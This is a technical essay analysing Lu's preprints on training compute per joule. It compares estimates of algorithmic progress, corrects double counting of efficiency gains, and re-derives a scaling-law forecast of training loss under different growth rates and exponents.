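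Other improvements, called algorithmic progress, reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose cleaner training text lets a model of the same size reach the same loss with half the tokens. Logical compute, which is 6ND, halves, and so does the energy, so E doesn't change. An optimizer that reduces the number of tokens needed also leaves E unchanged. Halving the tokens saves as much electricity as doubling throughput at the same power, but only the throughput gain raises E.

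Mixture-of-experts models reduce the operations that chips perform, but Lu counts every parameter, active or not, so the saving raises E.

Both of Lu's preprints blur this distinction. The 2025 preprint lists quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) and expert routing among the algorithmic gains that raise E, which is correct under Lu's convention. But it also lists data-pipeline work, which raises E if the pipeline delivers text to the chips faster but not if it selects better text.

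The 2026 preprint calibrates γ with an estimate of algorithmic progress. Lu takes a 16-month doubling time from work on image recognition and converts it to 0.75 doublings a year. Lu also converts a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 to 4.1 doublings a year. Lu warns that the two figures aren't comparable, since one concerns training a vision model and the other the cost of using a language model. The larger problem is that neither measures logical compute per joule, yet Lu plots 0.75 as one of the rates at which E might grow.

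Algorithmic progress should be counted in the scaling law rather than in compute per unit of time and power. A better training method lowers the constant K or changes the exponent κ, so the same compute gives a lower loss.

### Estimates for 2012 to 2023

The 16-month figure comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They tracked how much compute it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, which is 5.46 doublings in seven years, or 0.78 a year. This is close to the 0.75 that Lu gets from the rounded doubling time. The measurement is direct, but it covers a single old task in computer vision.

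For language models, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models to separate the improvement that came with more compute from that which came with later dates. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is 1.43 doublings of efficiency a year, or 2.7× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 2–6× a year.

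People often round the central estimate to a doubling time of 8 months or to 3× a year, which are 1.50 and 1.58 doublings a year. This rounding adds as much as 0.15 doublings a year, more than a third of the annual gain from chips.

It is hard to separate the effects of compute and time in a regression like this, because the later models were also larger. Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain, which was 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, by about a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would lower the average rate over those 11 years from 1.31 doublings a year to 1.01.

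### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They retrained small models with one component changed at a time, such as the optimizer, the activation function or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their individual gains, evidently because some of them helped with the same problem.

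The missing factor seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The biggest is the move from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind current language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs, and fitted a scaling law to each. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute. To reach a fairly high target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower one, 29 times as much.

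Different exponents have this effect because no single multiplier can convert one curve into the other. If the excess loss falls as C^(−κ_old) with the old design and as C^(−κ_new) with the new one, setting the two losses equal gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − κ_old/κ_new)

where C is the old design's compute. With equal exponents the gain is a constant. With a steeper new curve, it keeps growing for as long as developers keep adding compute.

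The other scale-dependent improvement was the 2022 scaling law's advice to use more training text for a given model size. Extrapolated to the compute of a large 2023 run, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains since 2012 come to:

- 352× from the move from LSTMs to early transformers
- 3.7× from the better balance between parameters and text
- 2.6× from everything else that Gundlach and colleagues counted, including a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, reduced to allow for overlap

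Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, or 1.06 doublings a year. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they come to about 20×, or 0.39 doublings a year. At that scale, algorithms improved no faster than chips.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their own rate of 2.1× a year with 2.83× a year for the 2024 estimate, but the two rates are not calculated over the same number of years. Growth of 2.83× a year for 11 years would give about 93,000×, not 22,000×. A 22,000× gain over 11 years is 2.5× a year, which is closer to 2.1×. Most of the remaining gap could come from better data and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), which the 3,360× total for the 2.1× rate excludes. Rough estimates in the literature put these gains at up to 3× and about 1.7×, which together would raise that total to around 17,000×.

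The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so the fitted curves have to be extrapolated across about six orders of magnitude to reach 2023 levels of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have a steeper curve, which would shrink the gain. But when they varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction, scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

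If the result is right, the measured rate also depends on what the new models are compared with. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over dense transformers stays at 2×, so the annual gain by that comparison is zero. The 63% rate can continue without any new inventions as long as developers keep buying more compute.

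Data may matter more than these experiments suggest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of filtered web pages, to the far larger UltraFineWeb, which uses trained classifiers to select text. It attributes most of the gain to data but warns against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers it possible that most software progress comes from better data. Under Lu's definition, γ would be the same either way, because better text and better model recipes both reduce C.

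### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss is an awkward measure of recent progress because developers train on different text and do much of their work after pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which a model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that

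capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much additional compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms.

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models each, and gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9, rounded to 6×, which is about 2.6 doublings of efficiency a year.

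Dividing by a small, poorly known k makes the answer unstable. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a saving of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. Their formula also assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, an assumption Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

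Part of the faster rate probably comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The switch also greatly increased the compute needed for each answer. A measure that counts only training compute includes the gain in performance but not this added compute.

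Some estimates are higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. The upper end describes catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model is built. It comes from grouping models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then fitting a line through the successive record lows in training compute at each score level. The median line falls 16× a year and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60×, equivalent to 4.0 and 5.9 doublings in efficiency a year.

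Critics of this estimate have raised several objections:

- The individual lines range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few models.
- The first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed, so some of the later fall is only the removal of waste. Excluding two likely cases, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average to 44× but leaves the median at 16×.
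- Small models can learn from the output of larger ones, and the calculation doesn't count the compute that went into the larger ones.
- Later models are more likely to use reasoning, which moves some of the cost from training to use, and their developers may have tuned them more closely to the benchmarks.

The outliers barely affect the median, so the objection about them is fairly weak. The objection about learning from larger models is more serious for γ. A company training a new frontier model has no better model to learn from, so it can't expect savings of 16× a year.

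| Estimate | Fixed target | Yearly factor | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 0.78 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Language-model performance | 2.7× | 1.43 (0.84–2.67) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Language-model loss | 1.3× | 0.39 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Language-model loss | 2.1× | 1.06 |
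| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 2.6 (0–5.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Combined benchmark score | 9× | 3.2 (1.6–5.3) |
| Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Benchmark index | 16–60× | 4.0–5.9 |

Agreement between a few of these numbers can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One comes from the compute used in training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one comes from the falling price of using models, corrected for cheaper hardware. They would be independent evidence for a single rate only if they all measured the same thing.

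For pre-training at frontier scale, the evidence fits roughly 1 to 1.6 doublings a year, though this range is a judgement. Disagreement over the rate of efficiency progress is important because, in Tadepalli's model of whether AI could accelerate its own development, uncertainty about it matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

### Fixed hardware and a fixed target

Training time alone can measure software progress if the chips and the target both stay the same, as they do in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds),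 a 31-fold speed-up. The record was down to 81.2 seconds by May 2026 (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*) and 77.34 seconds in June (Wang, 2026).

Overall, the record fell from 45 minutes by a factor of 35, or about 2.5 doublings a year, but progress was much faster at first. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025, which is nearly 4 doublings in about eight months. From then until June 2026 it fell by a further factor of 2.3, or roughly 0.9 doublings a year.

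METR's classification of the records explains most of the difference. The first 20 records mainly applied known techniques, while contestants invented a third of the ideas behind the later ones. Over the whole period, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and new inventions only 1.6. The early rate therefore reflects how outdated the starting code was more than how fast the field was moving.

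The speedrun combines throughput gains with algorithmic progress. Contestants raised E by rewriting kernels (the small programs that run on the chip) and using FP8 for part of the model. They also introduced a new optimizer, Muon, which reduces the training needed. Developers later used Muon in much larger models, including Kimi K2, but METR cautions that other tricks that help a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with 100 billion. The chips may draw more power because the code keeps them busier, so the energy saving is probably a little smaller than the speed-up.

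A separate optimizer contest counts training steps instead of seconds, which excludes throughput gains. Contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, so fewer steps mean less compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 attempts over two weeks and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction, or 0.03 doublings of efficiency.

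A longer comparison goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. METR cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill that puts the total speed-up on fixed hardware at 707×, with algorithmic progress of about 1.6–1.7× a year. Over roughly seven years, that allows a split:

| Source of the speed-up | Factor | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations for the same result | 27–41 | 0.68–0.77 |
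| Faster operations on the same chips | 17–26 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Total | 707 | 1.35 |

Only the middle row belongs in γ, so counting the whole speed-up would about double the rate. Even the middle row overstates what frontier developers can expect, because it includes the one-time switch to BF16 and starts from code that made poor use of a modern chip. Large runs already reach 30–40% of peak speed, so even perfect utilization would add only 1.3 to 1.7 doublings. The total is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, also cited by METR, Hans Gundlach found a cost reduction of only about 75×.

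The best-known figure for GPT-2 is a 600-fold fall in training cost. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reports matching GPT-2 with nanochat, his open-source training code (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73. Over seven years, cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is 1.3 doublings of cost efficiency a year.

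Only part of this cost reduction comes from software, because the chips also changed. OpenAI used 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, and Karpathy used 24.3 at about $3. The lower price per chip-hour accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the remaining factor of 221 comes from faster chips and better software combined.

Progress within nanochat is a cleaner measure, since every run on its leaderboard uses eight H100s and must beat GPT-2's score on the same 22 tests. A copy of the leaderboard on GitLink shows the time falling from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 2.02 hours in early March. The largest step, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from changing the dataset. If the chips still processed tokens at the same speed, that step cut time, energy and logical compute by 27% each and left E unchanged. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours. These records span five months at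 most, which is too short for a meaningful yearly rate.

### Why MLPerf's speed-up is different

Tschand and colleagues report that results on the MLPerf training benchmark improved 32-fold from its launch in 2018 to 2024, well ahead of Moore's law. The tasks are fixed, but companies choose how many chips to use, and the largest systems grew over those years.

In the benchmark's Llama 2 70B fine-tuning job, using 64 times as many chips made training 14 times faster without any better technology. Moore's law would predict an eightfold improvement over six years, so systems four times as large could account for the benchmark's entire lead over Moore's law if they scaled well.

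To isolate the effect of software, Tschand and colleagues also compared similar hardware running different software. Software changes alone improved energy efficiency by up to 28% while reducing speed by less than 1%, and shorter number formats improved it by up to 70%. These gains in operations or results per joule equal 0.36 and 0.77 doublings, but they are the best cases from single comparisons, and nearly all the benchmark's power data come from running trained models.

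### Adding the hardware and software rates

Algorithmic progress isn't part of E, but the two can be combined. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, so

effective compute per joule = G × C / (P × T) = G × E

where G is the amount of compute that a reference recipe would need to match the run's performance, divided by the compute the run used. Because this is a product, the growth rates of G and E add.

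*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the annual growth in total effective compute by multiplying 1.5× for cheaper hardware, 2.5× for higher spending and 3× for better algorithms. This gives 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10×. Leaving out the growth in spending gives 4.5× a year, or 2.2 doublings, but this measures effective compute per dollar.

With energy in the denominator, the chip trend of 40% a year and an algorithmic gain of 3× a year give

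0.49 + 1.58 ≈ 2.1

doublings a year, or 4.2× a year. This is the most straightforward way to reach Lu's γ of 2. It depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, as the table shows with the chip rate held at 0.49:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Algorithms | Chips plus algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| At 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 since 2019 | 0.68–0.77 | 1.17–1.26 |
| At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.06 | 1.55 |
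| Halving every 8.4 months | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| 3× a year | 1.58 | 2.07 |
| 6× a year | 2.58 | 3.07 |

Rounding 2.7× up to 3× is enough to move the sum from just below 2 to just above it.

E on its own grows much more slowly. Switching to 8-bit training would raise the hardware rate to 0.60 for five years, and the slight upward trend in utilization that Epoch AI found would add 0.14, for a total of 0.74. Growing sparsity can raise the measured rate for a while, but much of that increase comes from counting parameters that the model doesn't use. Training can sustain a rate near 2 only if algorithmic progress is included.

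The resulting rate describes effective compute per joule, or how quickly the energy needed for a given level of performance falls. That may well be what a developer cares about, but it no longer describes logical compute. Unlike an ordinary count of operations, it also depends on the reference recipe and the scale of the run.

The rates can be added only if they meet three conditions. First, they must count the same kind of operation, so that the C in E is the same C that algorithmic progress reduces. Nvidia's 45,000-fold inference gain does not meet this condition because it counts generated tokens. Second, the rates must be independent. Third, each improvement must be counted only once.

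Independence matters most for projections. The measured growth rates of G and E always add for a given set of runs, because the formula is an identity. But someone who combines a past rate for algorithms with a different future for hardware assumes that one doesn't affect the other, which is false when gains depend on scale.

The 63% annual gain over LSTMs came while compute budgets were growing about 4.1× a year, which roughly implies a gain proportional to C^0.35. Lu's projections hold power constant, so yearly compute grows only as fast as E. If E doubles 0.49 times a year, this part of algorithmic progress would slow from 0.71 doublings a year to 0.17, and the total would fall to 0.66 before counting any new inventions. Using the past rate of 1.58 in a constant-power projection is therefore too optimistic, because that rate partly reflects years in which companies were also buying far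 more chips and power.

### Counting an improvement twice

Lu's split of E into silicon, number formats, architecture and systems helps to show where double counting can occur:

| Improvement | Factor in Lu's split | Where it may also appear |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | Silicon | Speed records on newer hardware |
| 8-bit or 4-bit training | Number formats | Chip trends that switch to a shorter format |
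| Mixture-of-experts models | Architecture | Algorithmic progress |
| Faster kernels and communication | Systems | Trends in utilization |
| Better data and optimizers | None | Algorithmic progress |

Lu's calibration omits the last row. The four factors don't include better data or a better optimizer, even though such improvements contribute to the 16-month doubling time.

The gain from low precision is easy to count twice because vendors advertise a separate speed for each number format. At the advertised speeds, moving from 16-bit training on an H100 to 8-bit training on a B200 raises operations per joule by a factor of 1.59 × 2 ≈ 3.2. An analyst who uses the B200's 8-bit speed to calculate the silicon factor has already included the gain from the format. Multiplying by another 2 for the format gives 6.4, which adds a false 0.5 doublings a year over the two years between the chips. Measuring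 the silicon factor in one format throughout avoids this error.

With sparsity, the error can be much larger. Ling-mini-beta, the mixture-of-experts model that Tian and colleagues built, has 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total, and performs slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion. Assume that each operation takes the same energy in both models:

- Counting total parameters, as Lu does, raises E by a factor of 17.5/0.85 ≈ 20.6.
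- An estimate of algorithmic progress that counts only the operations performed gives the same design a gain of 6.1/0.85 ≈ 7.2.
- Multiplying the two gives 148, although the energy saved is only about 7.2-fold.

Counting either active or total parameters gives the right answer if E and G use the same count. With active parameters, sparsity leaves E unchanged and multiplies G by 7.2. With total parameters, sparsity multiplies E by 20.6, but G must be multiplied by 6.1/17.5 ≈ 0.35 because the dense model reaches nearly the same loss with about a third of the logical compute. The product is again 7.2. Published estimates of algorithmic progress normally count the operations performed, so adding them to a γ based on total parameters counts the benefit of sparsity twice.

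## How a yearly rate compounds into lower training loss

Lu uses γ to forecast how far training loss will fall over several years. The forecasts come from the relative-loss equation in the 2025 preprint, which combines steadily growing efficiency with a scaling law. With a γ of 0.5, a 32% fall in loss takes about 20 years, and with a γ of 2 it takes six. These times depend heavily on the scaling exponent, and the loss target in Lu's main example probably cannot be reached at any γ.

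### Deriving the relative-loss equation

The derivation has five steps:

1. Efficiency doubles γ times a year from a starting value E₀, so after t years it is E(t) = E₀ · 2^(γt).
2. Power stays constant at P₀, so training delivers E(t) · P₀ operations per year.
3. Adding up those operations from year 0 to year t gives the new compute, ΔC(t) = E₀P₀ · (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2). This is an integral, and the γ ln 2 appears because integrating an exponential divides it by its continuous growth rate.
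4. The baseline, C₀, is the compute from one year at the starting efficiency and power, or E₀P₀ × 1 year. Total compute, including the baseline, is C₀ · (1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2)).
5. In a scaling law without a floor, loss is proportional to C^(−κ). Dividing the loss at time t by the loss at the start cancels the constant.

The result is the relative loss:

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ ln 2))^(−κ)

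For example, if γ = 2, t = 6 and κ = 0.048, the exponent that Lu calls typical of large language models, efficiency doubles 12 times and 2^(γt) is 4,096. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 × 0.693 gives 2,954, and adding the baseline of 1 gives 2,955. Raising that to the power −0.048 gives 0.681, so almost 3,000 times the compute lowers the loss by 32%.

At γ = 0 the fraction becomes 0/0, but its limit is simple. When γ is very small, 2^(γt) − 1 is approximately γt ln 2, so the fraction approaches t and

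R(t) = (1 + t)^(−κ)

Each year then adds one more baseline's worth of compute.

When γ is positive, the exponential term eventually dominates and R becomes proportional to 2^(−κγt), so it falls by the same percentage every year. With κ = 0.048, the loss falls by 1.7% a year at γ = 0.5 and by 6.4% a year at γ = 2.

The long-run pace depends only on the product of κ and γ. Lu compares AI, with a κ of about 0.05, to a hypothetical Moore's law curve with a κ of 0.4 and a γ of 0.5. Lu suggests that AI may need a γ of at least 2 to make equally strong gains within a decade, but matching the curve's product of 0.2 would take a γ of 4. Lu gives no source for the 0.4, so the comparison is only an illustration.

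### The 3,000-year figure

Lu's main example starts from a loss of 1.0 nats per token, which a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs reaches after training for a year. The target is 0.68. Inverting the power law gives the compute needed:

C/C₀ = 0.68^(−1/0.048) ≈ 3,086

The first year accounts for one of those 3,086 units. If efficiency never improved, the same cluster would need another 3,085 years, which Lu rounds to 3,000. A cluster about 3,000 times larger could do the work in one year.

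| γ | Relative loss after 5 years | Relative loss after 10 years | Years to reach 0.68 | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 3,085 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.1 | 1,070× |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 11.1 | 2,140× |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 6.0 | 4,280× |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 4.2 | 6,420× |

Even the slow pace of Moore's law cuts 3,000 years to 20, because a quantity that doubles regularly grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. But every gain in the last column exceeds 1,000-fold, the upper estimate of how much chips can still improve before reaching physical limits, so part of the improvement would have to come from better software, shorter number formats or sparser models.

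The 3,000-year figure also depends on the length of the baseline period. Lu chose a year to match budget cycles and hardware purchases, and notes that weeks or months would give a curve of the same shape. Lu spreads the energy for Llama 3 405B's 80-day run over 12 months, which treats the cluster as busy for only 22% of the year. If the cluster trained all year, it would supply the compute for 3,085 more runs in about 680 years.

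The baseline matters less when efficiency is growing. At γ = 2, Lu doubles the baseline and reports that the time to reach a target rises from 5.06 to 5.78 years, a delay of 0.72 years. Lu calculates this delay with a linear approximation, 1/(γ ln 2), which is accurate only for small changes. Doubling the baseline doubles the compute needed, which takes one more doubling of efficiency, so the delay at γ = 2 is about half a year. This correction strengthens Lu's conclusion that the baseline has little effect when γ is high.

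### Values of the scaling exponent

The exponent has a much larger effect than the baseline because the compute needed is 0.68^(−1/κ), and a small κ makes 1/κ large. Kaplan and colleagues reported two exponents for compute. The first, 0.057, describes models they trained with the same batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates). The second, 0.050, corrects for the compute wasted by fixing the batch size, and they recommended it for predictions. Lu's 0.048 is close to the second.

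| κ | Source | Compute needed for R = 0.68 | Years at γ = 0 | Years at γ = 0.5 | Years at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | Lu, 2025 | 3,086× | 3,085 | 20.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.050 | Kaplan and colleagues, corrected | 2,240× | 2,240 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.057 | Kaplan and colleagues, same batch size | 868× | 867 | 16.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.063 | Lu, 2026 | 456× | 455 | 14.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.15 | Hoffmann and colleagues' published fit | 13× | 12 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

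Changing κ from 0.048 to 0.050 lowers the γ = 0 figure by more than 800 years, so the 3,000 years is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The times at γ = 2 vary much less, from 6.0 to 2.1 years.

In the last two rows, κ describes the loss above a floor, so R = 0.68 means that the excess over the floor has fallen by 32%. Subtracting a floor makes the exponent larger. For example, with a floor of 1.8, a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 reduces the total loss by 5% but halves the excess. The exponents for the two kinds of scaling law are therefore not interchangeable. In the 2026 preprint, Lu measures loss above the floor and uses an exponent of 0.063, less than half of what the 2022 scaling law gives. Lu does not explain where the number comes from.

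The 0.15 comes from using Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for model size and data, about 0.34 and 0.28, in the correct formula, κ = αβ/(α + β). The 2026 preprint corrects Lu's original formula, α/(α + β), which gives how fast the amount of text grows with compute instead of how fast loss falls. With the same exponents, the original formula would give a κ of about 0.54, and the 1.0-to-0.68 example would need only twice the baseline compute, or one more year with no improvement in efficiency. The mistake didn't affect the projections because Lu used 0.048 instead of calculating κ from the formula.

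The 2022 fit also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from a published graph and refitted the law. Their exponents were 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data, which give a κ of 0.178. With that value, reaching R = 0.68 takes 8.7 times the baseline compute, which means 7.7 years at γ = 0, 3.8 at γ = 0.5 and 1.8 at γ = 2.

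According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original fitting software stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed this cause. The software also produced confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate reconstruction from a published figure, in which the interval for the exponent that governs how to split compute between parameters and text was more than 40 times as wide as the original.

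Long projections can be far off even when the law is fitted correctly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the five-parameter law to four published sets of training runs. For each set, they ran the usual method and then searched for other parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

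Some of this disagreement comes from poor optimization, since the usual method missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. Better optimization may not fully resolve it, because in an example with artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best fit that disagreed by a factor of 75.

If the estimate of the compute needed is off by a factor of F, the date moves by about log₂(F)/γ years. A factor of 14 is 3.8 doublings and a factor of 146 is 7.2, so the date would move by 8 to 14 years at γ = 0.5 and by 2 to 4 years at γ = 2. Lu's main example extrapolates to 3,086 times the baseline, ten times further than these tests.

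### The irreducible loss

Both losses in the main example are below the estimated irreducible loss, which is a more basic problem. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss at 1.69 nats per token, and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. On either fit, no amount of compute could lower the loss to the example's starting value of 1.0, let alone to 0.68.

The floor, however, depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it. Llama 3 405B scored 0.542 bits per byte on the Pile. If a token covers about 4.3 characters, as in Kaplan and colleagues' dataset, that is roughly 1.6 nats per token, which is below both estimates of the floor. A different dataset might therefore allow lower losses than the 2022 law does. But by the same conversion, Lu's assumed starting loss would be about 0.34 bits per byte, 38% below Llama's score, and no comparable published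 result supports it.

Kaplan and colleagues had also warned against extending their law this far, noting that its predictions became inconsistent at large scale. Their formula for compute predicted that loss would keep falling as C^(−0.05), but their recipe for allocating compute added new text so slowly that loss could fall only as about C^(−0.03). The two curves crossed at roughly 1.7 nats per token and 10,000 petaFLOP-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. They expected the law to fail at or before that point.

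The 2020 paper estimates the compute at the crossing only to within a factor of ten in either direction. Llama 3 405B used 44 times as much compute as the central estimate and more than four times the upper end. The crossing also depends on the 2020 recipe. The 2022 law calls for much more text, so developers who followed it may have avoided the contradiction. Either way, Lu's example starts well outside the range in which the 2020 law was expected to work.

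With a floor, the same compute lowers the total loss by much less. Under the refitted law, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which 0.16 is above the floor. Doubling its compute would lower the total loss by about 0.9%, compared with 3.3% for every doubling under the law without a floor (κ = 0.048). With the floor, unlimited compute could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most 8%, a quarter of the 32% fall in Lu's example.

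Lu's 2026 preprint fixes this problem by applying the equation to the loss above the floor:

X(t) = (L(t) − E_floor)/(L(0) − E_floor)

The right-hand side of the equation is unchanged, so the times calculated for R also apply to X if κ is the same, but they describe a smaller improvement. Starting from Chinchilla, an X of 0.68 means the loss falls from 1.97 to 1.92. With the refitted exponent and a γ of 0.5, this drop takes 3.8 years, much less than the 20 years in the 2025 preprint, but it is only 2.5% of the total loss.

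That could still be a useful improvement. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than total loss, since even a small reduction in it could noticeably improve quality. How quickly a developer can reduce this distance further depends on the exponent κ. Halving it takes about 49 times as much compute with the refitted κ, but about 60,000 times as much with Lu's 2026 value of 0.063.

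### Constant power

Both preprints hold power constant, whereas power for frontier training has been growing by about 2.2× a year. The equation is easy to extend. If power doubles p times a year, E(t) · P(t) doubles γ + p times a year, and

R(t) = (1 + (2^((γ+p)t) − 1)/((γ + p) ln 2))^(−κ)

If power grows 2.2× a year, it doubles 1.14 times a year (p = 1.14). With γ = 0.5, compute per year then doubles 1.64 times a year, and Lu's example takes 7.2 years instead of 20.1. Power would by then be about 290 times its starting level. If 100,000 GPUs initially drew 150 MW, as Colossus did at that size, they would end up drawing over 43 GW. Growing power can shorten the projection a great deal, but the growth probably can't last long enough to reach the target.

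Lu calls constant power an upper bound on performance and argues that any deviation from it would slow progress. Rising power is an obvious counterexample. The claim is also wrong when total energy stays fixed, because energy buys more compute later, when efficiency is higher. Suppose γ is 2 and an organization has a fixed energy budget for one year:

- Using it evenly over the year delivers 2.16 times the baseline compute.
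- Using it all in the first six months, at double the power, delivers 1.44 times the baseline.
- Using it all in the last six months, again at double the power, delivers 2.89 times the baseline, or a third more than using it evenly.

An organization that cares only about total compute at the end of the year should therefore wait. An organization might have other reasons to train earlier, such as releasing a model before its competitors.

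### Training each model from scratch

C(t) is the sum of all compute since the start, including the baseline year. Such a sum would suit a single training run that never ended. But most developers train each new model from random initial parameters, so the compute used for the previous model doesn't carry over.

Lu responds that the equation describes a series of projects in which each builds on the ones before it. Developers do sometimes reuse a trained model. In upcycling, for example, they copy parts of a dense model to create the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, then train it further. They also keep better data and software. But lessons from an earlier project make later ones more efficient, which γ already includes, without adding the earlier project's operations to the new model.

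If every model instead starts from scratch and all runs have the same length and power, compute per model grows exactly as fast as efficiency, and relative loss is 2^(−κγt).

| γ | Years to R = 0.68, adding all past compute | Years to R = 0.68, training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,085 | never |
| 0.5 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

At a γ of 1 or more, accumulation changes the time required by about half a year at most, because recent compute is far larger than all earlier compute. At the two highest rates, training from scratch is slightly faster because the whole run benefits from the latest efficiency. At γ = 0.5, the difference is three years. At γ = 0, new models would never improve, so the 3,000-year figure applies only to an organization that keeps training the same model.

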